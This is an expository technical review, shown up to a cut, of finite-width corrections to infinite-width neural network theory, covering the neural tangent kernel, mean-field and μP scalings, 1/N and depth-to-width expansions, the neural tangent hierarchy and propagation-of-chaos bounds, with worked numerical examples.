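# Finite-width corrections and the late-training divergence of narrow and wide neural networks

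## Width and the two infinite-width limits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights, which training tunes to fit the function's outputs to data. It computes in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Depth is the number of layers, and width, N, is the number of neurons in a layer. In a convolutional network, long used for images, N is the number of channels in a layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, N is the size of the residual stream, the vector that carries each token's representation from layer to layer. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov et al., 2023) widens transformers by increasing N while keeping the number of attention heads fixed and letting the inner feedforward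 layers grow as 4N.

Very wide networks are easier to analyze than narrow ones. As the width N grows, averages over neurons lose their randomness, and training approaches a limit that theorists can describe with equations. Real networks have finite width, so they deviate from this limit by an amount that depends on width, depth, data and training time. These deviations matter in practice because narrow networks take less compute to train, and anyone using one to learn about a wide network needs to know when the two start to behave differently.

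### Gradient descent and the tangent kernel

Training starts from an initialization, a random draw of all the weights, usually from a Gaussian distribution. Different draws give different functions, and no draw is better than any other, so Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, treats the whole collection of possible networks as the basic object and studies its mean prediction and spread. Gradient descent then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, at a speed set by the learning rate η.

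Let f(x) be the network's output at input x, θ its weights, and take P training examples xᵢ with targets yᵢ. With the squared loss L = (1/2P) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², gradient descent in small steps gives

dθ/dt = −(η/P) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt = −(η/P) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), and the gradients are with respect to the weights. The first line is gradient descent and the second is the chain rule. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its value at two inputs sets how strongly an error at one of them moves the prediction at the other. Nothing in the derivation assumes a wide network. The kernel of an actual finite network goes by the name *empirical* tangent kernel, and it is awkward to work with, because it depends on the random initial weights and changes as they change.

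If K stayed constant, the second line would be a linear equation, which can be solved by splitting the error into eigenmodes. These are patterns over the data that the kernel only multiplies by a number λ, the eigenvalue. The error along each mode decays as e^(−ηλt), independently of the others. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, computed the three largest eigenvalues for a batch of 512 handwritten digits and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At a learning rate of 1, the error along the first mode falls by a factor of e in about 22 units of time, along the second in about 930 and along the third in about 1,280 (author's calculation). The first mode is nearly a constant function, so the network fits the average quickly, while the next pattern takes more than forty times as long. Late in training, the remaining loss is mostly from modes with small eigenvalues.

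### Averages over N neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), where neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ, and φ is the nonlinear function. Working out the gradients shows that its tangent kernel is an average,

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σⱼ βⱼ(x, x′),

in which βⱼ depends on the weights of neuron j alone. At initialization those weights are independent draws. If each βⱼ has variance σ², the sum of N of them has variance Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides the variance by N². The kernel's variance is therefore σ²/N, and its typical deviation from the mean is σ/√N.

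Suppose βⱼ has mean 1 and σ = 1 (author's calculation). At N = 100 the kernel typically differs from its mean by 0.1, or 10 percent, and its variance is 0.01. At N = 10,000 it typically differs by 1 percent, and its variance is 0.0001. Making the network a hundred times wider therefore reduces the typical deviation only tenfold. The effect on the loss is smaller, because a random error δ in the prediction adds δ² to the squared loss on average. Deviations of order 1/√N in the outputs therefore raise the loss by an amount of order 1/N.

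The argument is less obvious once training begins or the network has several hidden layers, since the neurons then influence one another, but the scaling still holds. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) tracks a network's order parameters through training. These are averaged quantities, such as kernels and predictions, that become deterministic at infinite width. To leading order, their fluctuations scale as 1/√N and their variance as 1/N. The constant of proportionality depends on depth, data and training time, and theorists have been calculating such corrections since 2019.

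### The NTK limit

Jacot and colleagues proved that, in a network with the 1/√N scaling, the kernel at initialization converges to a deterministic kernel as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. This limiting kernel is set by the depth, the nonlinearity and the scale of the initial weights and biases. They also proved that, in the same limit, the kernel stays constant throughout a fixed period of training, so every eigenmode keeps its eigenvalue and the simple exponential solution holds.

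Their experiments compared ten networks of width 500 with ten of width 10,000, each trained for 200 steps. The average kernel was nearly the same at both widths, but the narrow networks' kernels varied more from one network to another, as the 1/√N rule predicts. The narrow networks' kernels also grew during training, while the wide networks' kernels barely changed. Multiplying a kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate, so a growing kernel can speed up learning. In a further test on the digits, narrower networks did appear to converge faster than wider ones.

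Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, restated the result in terms of weights, showing that a wide network trains like its linearization, the linear approximation to f around the initial weights. For squared loss, they proved that the two stay within order 1/√N of each other at all times. The proof assumes that the learning rate is below a threshold and that the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue on the training set is positive. They then trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 digits for 131,072 steps, and the kernel's change was closer to order 1/N than to the bound's 1/√N. The initial kernel differs from its infinite-width value by order 1/√N, so in this regime most of a wide network's kernel error is present before training starts. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that a network's own initial kernel predicted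 its training better than the infinite-width kernel did.

The drawback of this limit is that the network's features, the activations of its hidden neurons, hardly change during training. With an output scale of 1/√N, the gradient reaching any one neuron is of order 1/√N, so its activation moves by about that much. The output scale multiplies this change by another 1/√N, so each neuron changes the output by order 1/N, and N neurons together change it by order one. The network can therefore fit the data while every neuron's activation stays almost where it started. Halverson objects that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning", and few researchers would disagree, since so much of its practical success depends on networks learning representations suited to their task.

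### The mean-field limit and μP

A different scaling lets the features change during training, even in the infinite-width limit. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) wrote the output as an average over neurons, with a factor of 1/N instead of 1/√N, and used updates that amount to a learning rate N times larger. Each neuron's parameters change by an amount of order one, and its contribution to the output is weighted by 1/N, so the total change in the output across all N neurons is again of order one.

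Mei and colleagues treat neurons as particles. The network's output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how many have weights near each value. As N grows and the step size shrinks, this distribution of weights follows a deterministic partial differential equation. They tested the equation on a small problem in which the network classifies 40-dimensional points drawn from two Gaussians with the same center, one wide and one narrow. With 800 neurons, the histogram of weight sizes closely matched the equation's solution during training. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach analyzed the same kind of limit for two-layer networks in the same year.

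*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies the parameterizations of deep networks. A parameterization here specifies how three things scale with powers of the width N: a multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of the initial weights, and the learning rate. Some choices make the network blow up, and others leave its output frozen. Every other choice has an infinite-width limit, and Yang and Hu proved that in this limit either the features evolve or the network follows a fixed kernel, never both. A kernel that drifts a little during training can therefore occur only at finite width.

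The NTK parameterization falls on the fixed-kernel side, as does the standard parameterization found in common software once its learning rate shrinks as 1/N to prevent a blow-up. On the feature-learning side, Yang and Hu identified the scaling in which every layer changes as much as it can without instability, and called it the maximal update parameterization, or μP. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. Some published definitions of μP use a learning rate proportional to N and others a constant one, but they describe the same dynamics because factors in the weights can offset a factor in the learning rate.

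Yang and Hu could compute the feature-learning μP limit exactly for Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words around it, and for a task of recognizing characters from a few examples. In the kernel limit, the Word2Vec vectors for US cities and states were essentially random, whereas in the μP limit the cities separated from the states. On both tasks, the infinite-width μP network outperformed both the kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they widened.

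### From lazy to rich training

Both scalings are settings of a single dial. Bordelon and Pehlevan write the network as

f(x) = (1/(γN)) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(hⱼ(x))

with learning rate Nγ², where hⱼ(x) is the input to neuron j of the last hidden layer. To get the speed of the predictions, add up N squared gradients of order 1/(γN)², which gives 1/(γ²N), and multiply by the learning rate: the result is of order one, whatever γ and N are. To get the speed of the features, multiply a single gradient of order 1/(γN) by the learning rate, which leaves γ. So γ sets how far the features travel while the predictions cover a given distance. At small γ training is lazy, meaning that the features barely move. At large γ it is rich, and they change substantially.

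The NTK parameterization corresponds to γ = 1/√N. Putting in numbers (author's calculation, constants of order one left out):

| Choice of γ | Output scale | Learning rate | Feature speed, N = 100 | Feature speed, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (μP, rich) | 1/N | N | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 0.05 at every width (lazy) | 20/N | N/400 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| γ = 1/√N (NTK) | 1/√N | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The bottom row is easy to misread when comparing widths. Widening a network in the NTK parameterization both reduces the noise and makes training lazier, and the two effects are hard to separate afterwards, so a fair test of width holds γ fixed. Vyas and colleagues compared the two parameterizations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using convolutional networks set up to behave identically at width 128. Wider networks trained more slowly and did worse in the NTK parameterization, but in μP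 they trained slightly faster and approached their limit at smaller widths.

Lazy training does not require width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term and showed that essentially any model with an output near zero at initialization will train like its linearization if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor α, which plays the same role as 1/γ. This factor also multiplies the random initial output, which at N = 100 and γ = 0.05 has a typical size of about 2 after scaling, larger than targets of ±1 (author's calculation). Experimenters avoid this problem by subtracting the initial function. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes training α[f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀)], where θ₀ is the initial weights, and dividing the learning rate by α² so that early training runs at the same speed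 for every α.

### What the limits hold fixed

Both limits take N to infinity while holding other quantities fixed. Jacot and colleagues fix the dataset, the depth and the training time. Lee and colleagues' theorem covers unlimited training time but still requires a finite dataset. In their experiments, the gap between a network and its linearization grew with the number of examples. Mei and colleagues fix the span of training time and require N to be much larger than the number of parameters per neuron. Yang and Hu fix the number of training steps and the input dimension.

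"Infinite width" defines a specific regime only if we also state whether anything else grows with the width. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, treat training as Bayesian updating of a probability distribution over weights, and derive the lazy theory for many neurons and limited data. When the amount of data grows in proportion to the width, feature learning returns.

A single eigenmode illustrates the effect of training time (author's calculation). Let its eigenvalue be a Gaussian random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/√N, and set the learning rate to 1. An infinitely wide network has error e^(−t) at time t, while the average over finite networks is e^(−t) multiplied by e^(t²/2N). At N = 100, the average error is 0.5 percent too high at t = 1 and 65 percent too high at t = 10. At N = 10,000, it reaches those same percentages at t = 10 and t = 100. The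 discrepancy at any fixed time vanishes as the network widens, but it grows with further training if the width is fixed. By t = 10 this mode has almost no error left, so a 65 percent increase is very small in absolute terms. Whether the effect matters for the total loss depends on how the noise affects the slow modes, which can't be determined from a single mode.

### Finite-width variance and finite-width bias

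The discrepancy in that example is already an average over initializations, so averaging more networks would not remove it. We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of excess loss.

Ensembling means training several copies of a network from different initializations, on the same data in the same order, and averaging their outputs. Vyas and colleagues use it to split the expected gap in loss between a narrow network and an infinitely wide one into finite-width variance, which a very large ensemble of narrow networks removes, and finite-width bias, which remains. For squared loss, the finite-width variance equals the variance of the outputs across initializations, and averaging E independent networks divides it by E.

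Suppose the target at some input is 1 and the infinite-width network outputs 0.9, for a squared error of 0.01 (author's calculation). A narrow network outputs 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, depending on its initialization. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.075, or 0.065 more than the infinite-width network's error. This excess is the sum of bias and variance. The mean output is 0.75, with a squared error of 0.0625, so the bias is 0.0625 − 0.01 = 0.0525 and the variance is 0.075 − 0.0625 = 0.0125. Averaging the outputs of two narrow networks lowers the expected error to 0.06875, and averaging a million lowers it to about 0.0625, which is still about six times the infinite-width network's error.

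Nobody can train a realistic network at infinite width, so experiments use the widest practical one instead. The biases they measure are gaps from that network, and these are too small if it has not converged to the infinite-width limit.

Both quantities also depend on whether training repeats its data. In online training, each example is used only once. Mei and colleagues assume this, arguing that large applications visit each example at most a few times. Every new batch then contains only examples the network has not trained on, so the training loss tracks performance on fresh data, and the number of steps fixes the amount of data. When training instead passes over a finite set many times, the network can memorize that set. The training loss can then differ from the test loss, and networks of different widths may agree on one but not the other. A kernel on P examples has at most P eigenvalues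 per output. If the smallest is above zero, every mode is eventually learned, which allows Lee and colleagues to bound the error at all times. In online training from a continuous distribution, the eigenvalues generally approach zero, so there are slower modes still to learn however long training lasts.

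## First corrections around the kernel limit, from 2019

The 1/√N rule gives only the typical size of a fluctuation. To calculate how a particular statistic of a finite network, such as an average kernel, differs from its infinite-width value, theorists use a 1/N expansion. They write the statistic as its infinite-width value plus c₁/N, plus c₂/N², and so on, and calculate the coefficients. The infinite-width value alone is a good approximation only if c₁/N is small. In 2019 several groups calculated the first corrections around the kernel limit and found that they can grow with both training time and depth.

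### The fourth moment of a random network

The easiest place to start is a network that has not yet trained. Take the one-hidden-layer network f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), fix the input, and let the outgoing weights aⱼ be independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Write φⱼ for the activation of neuron j. At infinite width the central limit theorem makes f Gaussian across initializations, and a Gaussian's fourth moment is three times the square of its variance. The variance here is E[φ²] at every width. The fourth moment is

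E[f⁴] = (1/N²) Σ E[aᵢaⱼaₖaₗ] E[φᵢφⱼφₖφₗ]

where the sum runs over all choices of four neurons. A term vanishes unless each neuron in it appears an even number of times. In N of the terms the same neuron appears four times, and each of these contributes 3E[φ⁴]. In another 3N(N − 1) terms two different neurons appear twice each, and these contribute E[φ²]² apiece. Subtracting the Gaussian value leaves

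E[f⁴] − 3E[f²]² = (3/N)(E[φ⁴] − E[φ²]²)

For the ReLU function, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and unit Gaussian inputs, E[φ²] = 1/2 and E[φ⁴] = 3/2. The excess is therefore 15/(4N). Dividing it by the squared variance, 1/4, gives an excess kurtosis of 15/N, or 0.15 at N = 100 (author's calculation).

The excess arises because f is exactly Gaussian for fixed hidden activations, with a variance equal to the average of φⱼ² over the neurons. In a finite network this average varies between initializations, so the distribution of f across networks is a mixture of narrower and broader Gaussians, which has heavy tails.

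Antognini (2019), in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, checked the prediction by drawing 100 million random ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons. The distribution of their outputs differed from a Gaussian in the way the expansion predicts. Across widths from 8 to 148, the deviation shrank as N^(−1.07), slightly faster than 1/N because of the narrowest networks. Antognini drew the weights from a uniform distribution, which changes the coefficient of the predicted excess kurtosis from 15 to about 3.5 (author's calculation) but not its 1/N scaling.

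The full expansion needs the joint statistics of outputs at several inputs. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2021) give the formula for four different inputs in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*. They use cumulants, the parts of each moment that lower moments do not account for. Odd cumulants vanish, the fourth is of order 1/N, the sixth is of order 1/N², and so on. The fourth cumulant is therefore the only new quantity needed to order 1/N.

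Naveh and colleagues also used it to correct predictions for trained networks. They trained with random noise and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero, until the outputs settled into a stable distribution. The 1/N correction was small with very few training examples and, to their surprise, small again with many. The theory describes only this end state, not how the correction develops during training.

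### Counting powers of N

Training depends on gradients as well as outputs, and sums like the one above soon become unmanageable. In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) found the power of N without computing these sums by adapting Feynman diagrams, which physicists draw to keep track of the terms in a Gaussian integral.

The method uses Isserlis' theorem, by which the average of a product of Gaussian variables is a sum over all the ways of pairing them up. For example, it gives the average of f⁴ for a linear network with one hidden layer and input 1, f = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ. In the diagram for each pairing, the four factors of f are points, and a line joins two points whenever the pairing matches their a's or their w's. Every point has two lines, so the lines form closed loops. All the points on a loop share one neuron, which can be any of the N, so each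 loop contributes a factor of N. Each point contributes 1/√N from the output scale. Three diagrams have two loops and contribute N²/N² = 1 each, while six have one loop and contribute N/N² = 1/N each. The total is E[f⁴] = 3 + 6/N (author's calculation), which agrees with the formula above when φ(z) = z.

Derivatives add one rule. If two factors are derivatives of f with respect to the same weight, summed over all weights, a line must join them. Dyer and Gur-Ari call a group of factors joined in this way a cluster. If a product has m factors, forming e clusters of even size and o clusters of odd size, its average is at most of order N^s, where

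s = e + o/2 − m/2

The mean tangent kernel is a product of two first derivatives that form one even cluster, so s = 1 − 1 = 0 and the kernel is of order one. Its rate of change at the start of training has four factors, with three derivatives in one cluster and the undifferentiated output f alone in another. Both clusters are odd, so s = 1 − 2 = −1 and the kernel changes at an average rate of order 1/N.

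Every higher time derivative of the kernel obeys the same bound. Dyer and Gur-Ari concluded from this that the kernel's mean change is of order 1/N at any fixed time, which is tighter than the earlier bound of 1/√N. Their argument assumes that one can sum the Taylor series in time and take the large-width limit in either order. This is safe only for a fixed training time, so the result gives little information about training times that grow with the width.

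The general rule is a conjecture, but Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for linear networks, for ReLU networks when all the inputs are the same, and for networks with smooth nonlinearities and one hidden layer. They also measured the exponents in networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. For the average that governs the kernel's rate of change, the predicted exponent was −1, and they found −0.98 in linear networks, −1.03 in ReLU networks and −1.01 in tanh networks. The bound was loose in another case, where the rule allowed an exponent as high as −1 and the ReLU networks had −2.01. The rule also doesn't give the coefficients, which determine how wide a network must be for the corrections to be small.

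### A hierarchy of kernels

Finding the coefficients means following the kernel through training. The kernel K depends on the weights, and gradient descent moves the weights, so the chain rule gives its rate of change. With a learning rate of 1,

dK(x, x′)/dt = −(1/P) Σᵢ K₃(x, x′, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where K₃(x, x′, xᵢ) = ∇K(x, x′) · ∇f(xᵢ) is a new kernel that takes three inputs. It has the same form as the equation for f itself, with K₃ in place of K. But K₃ depends on the weights too, and it changes at a rate that depends on a four-input kernel K₄, which in turn depends on K₅, without end. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, gave this chain of equations its name, and Dyer and Gur-Ari derived it at about the same time.

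Huang and Yau showed that the infinite chain of equations can be cut off. They proved that, for smooth nonlinearities and up to logarithmic factors, the bound on each successive kernel is smaller by a factor of 1/√N: K₃ is at most of order 1/√N, K₄ of order 1/N, and K₅ of order N^(−3/2). At initialization the leading part of every odd kernel is zero, so K₃ starts at order 1/N and grows only through K₄. K therefore changes at a rate of at most order (1 + t)/N. This explains why, in the 2019 experiments on linearized networks, the kernel's change was closer to 1/N than to the proven bound of 1/√N.

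Huang and Yau cut the chain by freezing the kernel with p inputs at its initial value. With p = 2, this is ordinary kernel training with the network's own initial kernel. Larger values of p let the kernel evolve. Their bound on the resulting error in the outputs is of order

(1 + t) t^(p−1) √P / N^(p/2)

multiplied by either t or P/λ, whichever is smaller, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel on the training set. Once t is well above 1, the dependence on time and width in the displayed expression is roughly (t/√N)^p. Adding kernels to the hierarchy therefore helps a great deal while t is much smaller than √N, and stops helping as t approaches √N.

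The theorem also holds only for a limited training time t. Leaving out constants and logarithms, t must stay below both √(λN/P) and N^(p/(2p+2)). At N = 10,000, the second limit is about 22 for p = 2 and 40 for p = 4, and it stays below 100 for any p (author's calculation). Making the network a hundred times wider extends this limit by less than a factor of ten. To cover training to convergence, Huang and Yau need a width much larger than P³, even with p = 3, which means more than a billion neurons per layer for 1,000 training examples (author's calculation). These are worst-case guarantees, and real networks may follow the truncated equations for much longer.

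Dyer and Gur-Ari calculated the order-1/N correction itself. They dropped K₅ and all later terms, which contribute only at order 1/N², so K₄ stays constant. They then inserted the infinite-width training error into the remaining equations and integrated. One part of the kernel's change is K₃ times the training error, integrated over time, and the other is K₄ times two factors of the error, integrated twice. On a two-class digit problem with ten images per class, the predicted output and kernel curves followed those of real networks. The calculation takes the network's own kernels at initialization as given, so it corrects for the kernel's change during training but not for its random starting value.

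The modes that the network learns slowly contribute most to these integrals. If the error along an eigenmode decays as e^(−λt), where λ is now that mode's own eigenvalue, it contributes 1/λ to the single integral and 1/(2λ²) to the double one (author's calculation). With the same initial error, a mode learned ten times more slowly therefore has ten times the effect on the kernel through K₃ and a hundred times the effect through K₄. The correction can thus keep building up late in training, when the remaining error is mostly in slow modes.

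### Depth divided by width

Depth enlarges the correction even before training begins. Consider a ReLU network with D hidden layers of N neurons each and weights of variance 2/N, which keeps the average signal the same size from layer to layer. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared size of the signal by an independent random factor, (2/N) Σⱼ φⱼ², with mean 1 and variance (4/N)(3/2 − 1/4) = 5/N. The average square of that factor is 1 + 5/N. After D layers it compounds to (1 + 5/N)^D, which is close to e^(5D/N), and the excess kurtosis of the output is 3[(1 + 5/N)^D − 1]. Putting in numbers (author's calculation):

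| Hidden layers | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 0.153 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 391 | 1.94 | 0.154 |

How far a network is from Gaussian depends almost entirely on the ratio of its depth to its width, D/N, so a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons is about as far from Gaussian as one with a single layer of 100.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved the corresponding result for the tangent kernel of a ReLU network at a single input:

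E[K²] / E[K]² ≃ exp(5D/N)

where ≃ means that the left side lies between two fixed multiples of the right. With those multiples set to one (author's calculation), ten layers of 100 neurons give a ratio of 0.1 and a value of 1.65, so the kernel's standard deviation is about 0.8 times its mean. A hundred layers of 100 neurons give a ratio of 1 and a value of 148, and the standard deviation is about 12 times the mean. At that ratio, a few initializations have enormous kernels and most have kernels well below the average, and this remains true however wide the network is, as long as the depth grows in proportion.

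If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/N over the layers replaces D/N. A network with nine layers of 1,000 neurons and one layer of 10 has a sum of 0.109, compared with 0.1 for ten layers of 100, so the single narrow layer makes it the noisier of the two (author's calculation).

Hanin and Nica also calculated how much the kernel changes in the first training step on one example. The average change relative to the mean kernel, leaving out the learning rate, is of order (D²/(N n₀)) exp(5D/N), where n₀ is the input dimension. At fixed depth this is of order 1/N, in line with the hierarchy. But if depth, width and input dimension all grow together, the change does not vanish, so even an infinitely large network in the NTK parameterization can learn features if it is deep enough. However, gradient training of these networks becomes numerically unstable unless D/N is fairly small. Hanin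 and Nica conjectured that a useful regime exists at small but nonzero D/N, where networks are stable enough to train and the kernel changes enough for them to learn.

They suggested that existing 1/N expansions "can be promoted to d/n expansions", where d is depth and n is width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a book based on research with Hanin, develops a theory of this kind. In it, each layer passes on the non-Gaussianity and kernel noise it receives and adds more, of order 1/N. After D layers, the first correction is therefore of order D/N, the second of order (D/N)², and so on, which makes D/N the natural expansion parameter. In the table above, the first correction alone would be 15D/N. It gives 0.15 at a ratio of 0.01, which is nearly exact, and 1.5 at a ratio of 0.1, where the true value is about 1.9. At a ratio of 1 it gives 15, but the true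 value is 391.

This counting assumes a suitable scale for the initial weights. If the weights are too large or too small, signals grow or shrink exponentially with depth, even at infinite width. The scale between these two cases is called critical, and for ReLU networks it is the variance of 2/N used here.

### Calculating the corrected kernel

Roberts and Yaida derived many of the layer-to-layer formulas but omitted the plots that verify them from the book. Guillen, Misof and Gerken implemented the theory in working code in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025; ICML 2026). They extended Feynman diagrams to the tangent kernel in a form that gives the coefficients as well as the powers of N.

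Guillen and colleagues work through the network one layer at a time, tracking the infinite-width kernels and a small set of corrections: the fourth cumulant of the neurons' inputs, the covariance between those inputs and the tangent kernel, the tangent kernel's variance, and the shifts in the average kernels. Each quantity in a layer depends on Gaussian averages over the layer before it. Five diagrams contribute to the mean tangent kernel at order 1/N, and Guillen and colleagues know of no earlier derivation of the resulting formula for general nonlinearities.

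They compared the result with 100,000 randomly initialized networks that used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. At the fourth layer, the infinite-width value plus its 1/N correction closely matched the kernel for two different inputs, averaged over these networks, at widths above about 20. So one correction term is enough for a shallow network before training, even at widths far smaller than those in common use.

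Guillen and colleagues also proved that, for ReLU and other nonlinearities that scale with their input, the average of K(x, x) has no finite-width correction at any order. Hanin and Nica's exact formula for the ReLU average already had this property. The kernel for two different inputs does have a correction, and so does the variance of K(x, x), which grows exponentially with D/N. An average kernel that agrees with theory is therefore weak evidence that an individual network behaves like an infinitely wide one.

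A further theorem, on stability, shows that if the initial weights are critical at infinite width, the finite-width statistics involving the tangent kernel are critical too. In ReLU networks of width 200 with up to 30 layers, the average kernel grew linearly with depth at the critical weight variance and exponentially above it. These results cover fully connected networks at initialization. Predicting training to order 1/N also requires K₃ and K₄. Guillen and colleagues provide diagram rules for both, but they do not train any networks in their experiments.

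### Networks that reuse their weights

The ratio D/N comes from networks whose layers have independent weights. A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every position of an input sequence, so on a long sequence it acts like a deep network with shared weights. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, showed that such a network deviates from the infinite-width prediction much sooner than one with independent weights.

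Seleznova analyzed linear recurrences, which several recent models for long sequences use as building blocks. In the simplest case, each step multiplies a vector of N numbers by the same random matrix, whose entries are complex Gaussians of variance 1/N. At infinite width, the average squared size of the vector stays at 1 forever. At finite width, after k = c√N steps, it approaches

(2/c²) sinh(c²/2)

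as N grows. For N = 10,000, this is 4 percent too large after 100 steps, 81 percent too large after 200, and about ten times too large after 300 (author's calculation). A feedforward network of the same width with 100 layers has a D/N of only 0.01. The nature of the failure differs as well. In feedforward networks the average signal stays stable and the fluctuations around it grow, while in the recurrence the average itself explodes. Repeated multiplication by one matrix amplifies the same few directions each time, and independent matrices do not.

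For small c, the formula is approximately 1 + k⁴/(24N²) (author's calculation). The first correction to this average is of order 1/N², which shrinks faster with width than 1/N, but its coefficient grows as the fourth power of the number of steps. It is therefore hard to tell from the power of N alone when an infinite-width theory fails.

The signal grows at least as much with real Gaussian matrices as with complex ones, and gradients grow in the same way as they travel back through the recurrence. In simulations with ReLU, the signal grew even faster than in the linear case, while in feedforward networks with independent weights it stayed close to 1. Like the corrected kernels, these results describe networks before training.

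### How narrowness both helps and harms

In the NTK parameterization, an infinitely wide network of fixed depth does not learn features, so feature learning appears in expansions around the kernel limit as a finite-width correction. To order 1/N, the total correction combines random variation in the initial kernel, which adds error, with movement of the kernel during training, which can adapt it to the task. We therefore cannot tell from a formula for the total whether a narrower network will do better or worse.

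Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found both outcomes. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 images and compared each with its infinite-width kernels. One was fully connected, with three layers of width 2,048. The other two were convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels. One of these flattened its final layer into a long vector, and the other averaged it over all image positions (pooling). The baseline networks used a small learning rate and no regularization, to stay close to the kernel theory.

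The infinite versions of the fully connected network and the flattened convolutional network beat the finite ones, but with pooling, the finite convolutional network beat the infinite one. Although Lee and colleagues gave the kernels some advantage over the unregularized baselines by tuning a regularization setting, the fully connected kernel also beat finite networks that used weight decay, early stopping or a large learning rate.

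Averaging the outputs of many fully connected networks closed their gap with the kernel, so their disadvantage came mostly from finite-width variance. Ensembling also improved pooled convolutional networks, and the ensembles performed much better than the best comparable kernels. This remaining advantage is a finite-width bias, which in this case lowers the loss.

A separate experiment supports the view that the pooled network gained by leaving the kernel regime. Lee and colleagues trained its linearization, which keeps the kernel fixed, for more than 10 million steps. The linearization reached less than 90 percent accuracy on the training images and about 70 percent on test images, worse than both the ordinary finite network and the infinite kernel. It did poorly partly because pooling gives the kernel a very wide range of eigenvalues, so some modes train extremely slowly. The pooled network's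 lead over its kernel also depends on the data. After a suitable rescaling of the images, the kernel came within 1 to 2 percentage points of the network.

Performance usually improved with width, but the flattened convolutional network in the NTK parameterization did best at an intermediate width. All of these networks had more than enough parameters to fit their data, so this was not the well-known dip in performance that occurs when a network has barely enough. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to weight sharing. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so its internal features shift when the image shifts. Without pooling, this property has no effect on the outputs at infinite width, and only a network far from the kernel regime can benefit from it. Combining weight decay with early stopping raised the flattened network's accuracy by a further 10 to 15 percentage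 points, making it more accurate than its kernels.

Naveh and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by calculation. In their theory, the infinite-width prediction for a convolutional network without pooling is the same with or without weight sharing, but the first 1/N correction depends on whether weights are shared. The correction can therefore improve predictions on images, even though it arises because the network is too narrow for the limit to hold.

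Expanding around μP instead of the kernel limit lets theorists vary the noise while holding the amount of feature learning fixed.

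## Two-layer networks: how the required width grows with training time

In a two-layer network under μP, each neuron's weights move downhill on a landscape that depends on the weights of all the other neurons. At infinite width the landscape is deterministic, so each neuron follows a path that depends only on its starting weights. The required width is the smallest N that keeps a finite network's neurons near those paths up to time T. Here T is the step size times the number of steps, so with a step size of 0.001, T = 20 means 20,000 steps (author's calculation).

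### An exponential bound

The neurons start as independent draws, but training makes them interact, because each neuron's gradient depends on the error of the whole network. In a very wide network, one neuron has little effect on any other, so a small group of neurons stays nearly independent as training continues. Probability theorists call this propagation of chaos. Mei and colleagues proved it for their mean-field equation in 2018, with an explicit bound on the error.

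The usual argument compares the network with N imaginary neurons that have the same starting weights but follow the infinite-width paths. Let u be the largest distance between a real neuron and its counterpart. It grows for two reasons. A sample of N neurons produces a slightly wrong landscape, which changes every velocity by some ε of order 1/√N. A neuron that is already displaced also moves at a different velocity from its counterpart, by at most Lu, where L is the largest rate at which velocities change with position. Together these give

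du/dt ≤ Lu + ε, and therefore u(T) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

The second step is Grönwall's inequality. Squaring the result gives a squared error of order e^(2LT)/N, which theorists often shorten to exp(T)/N.

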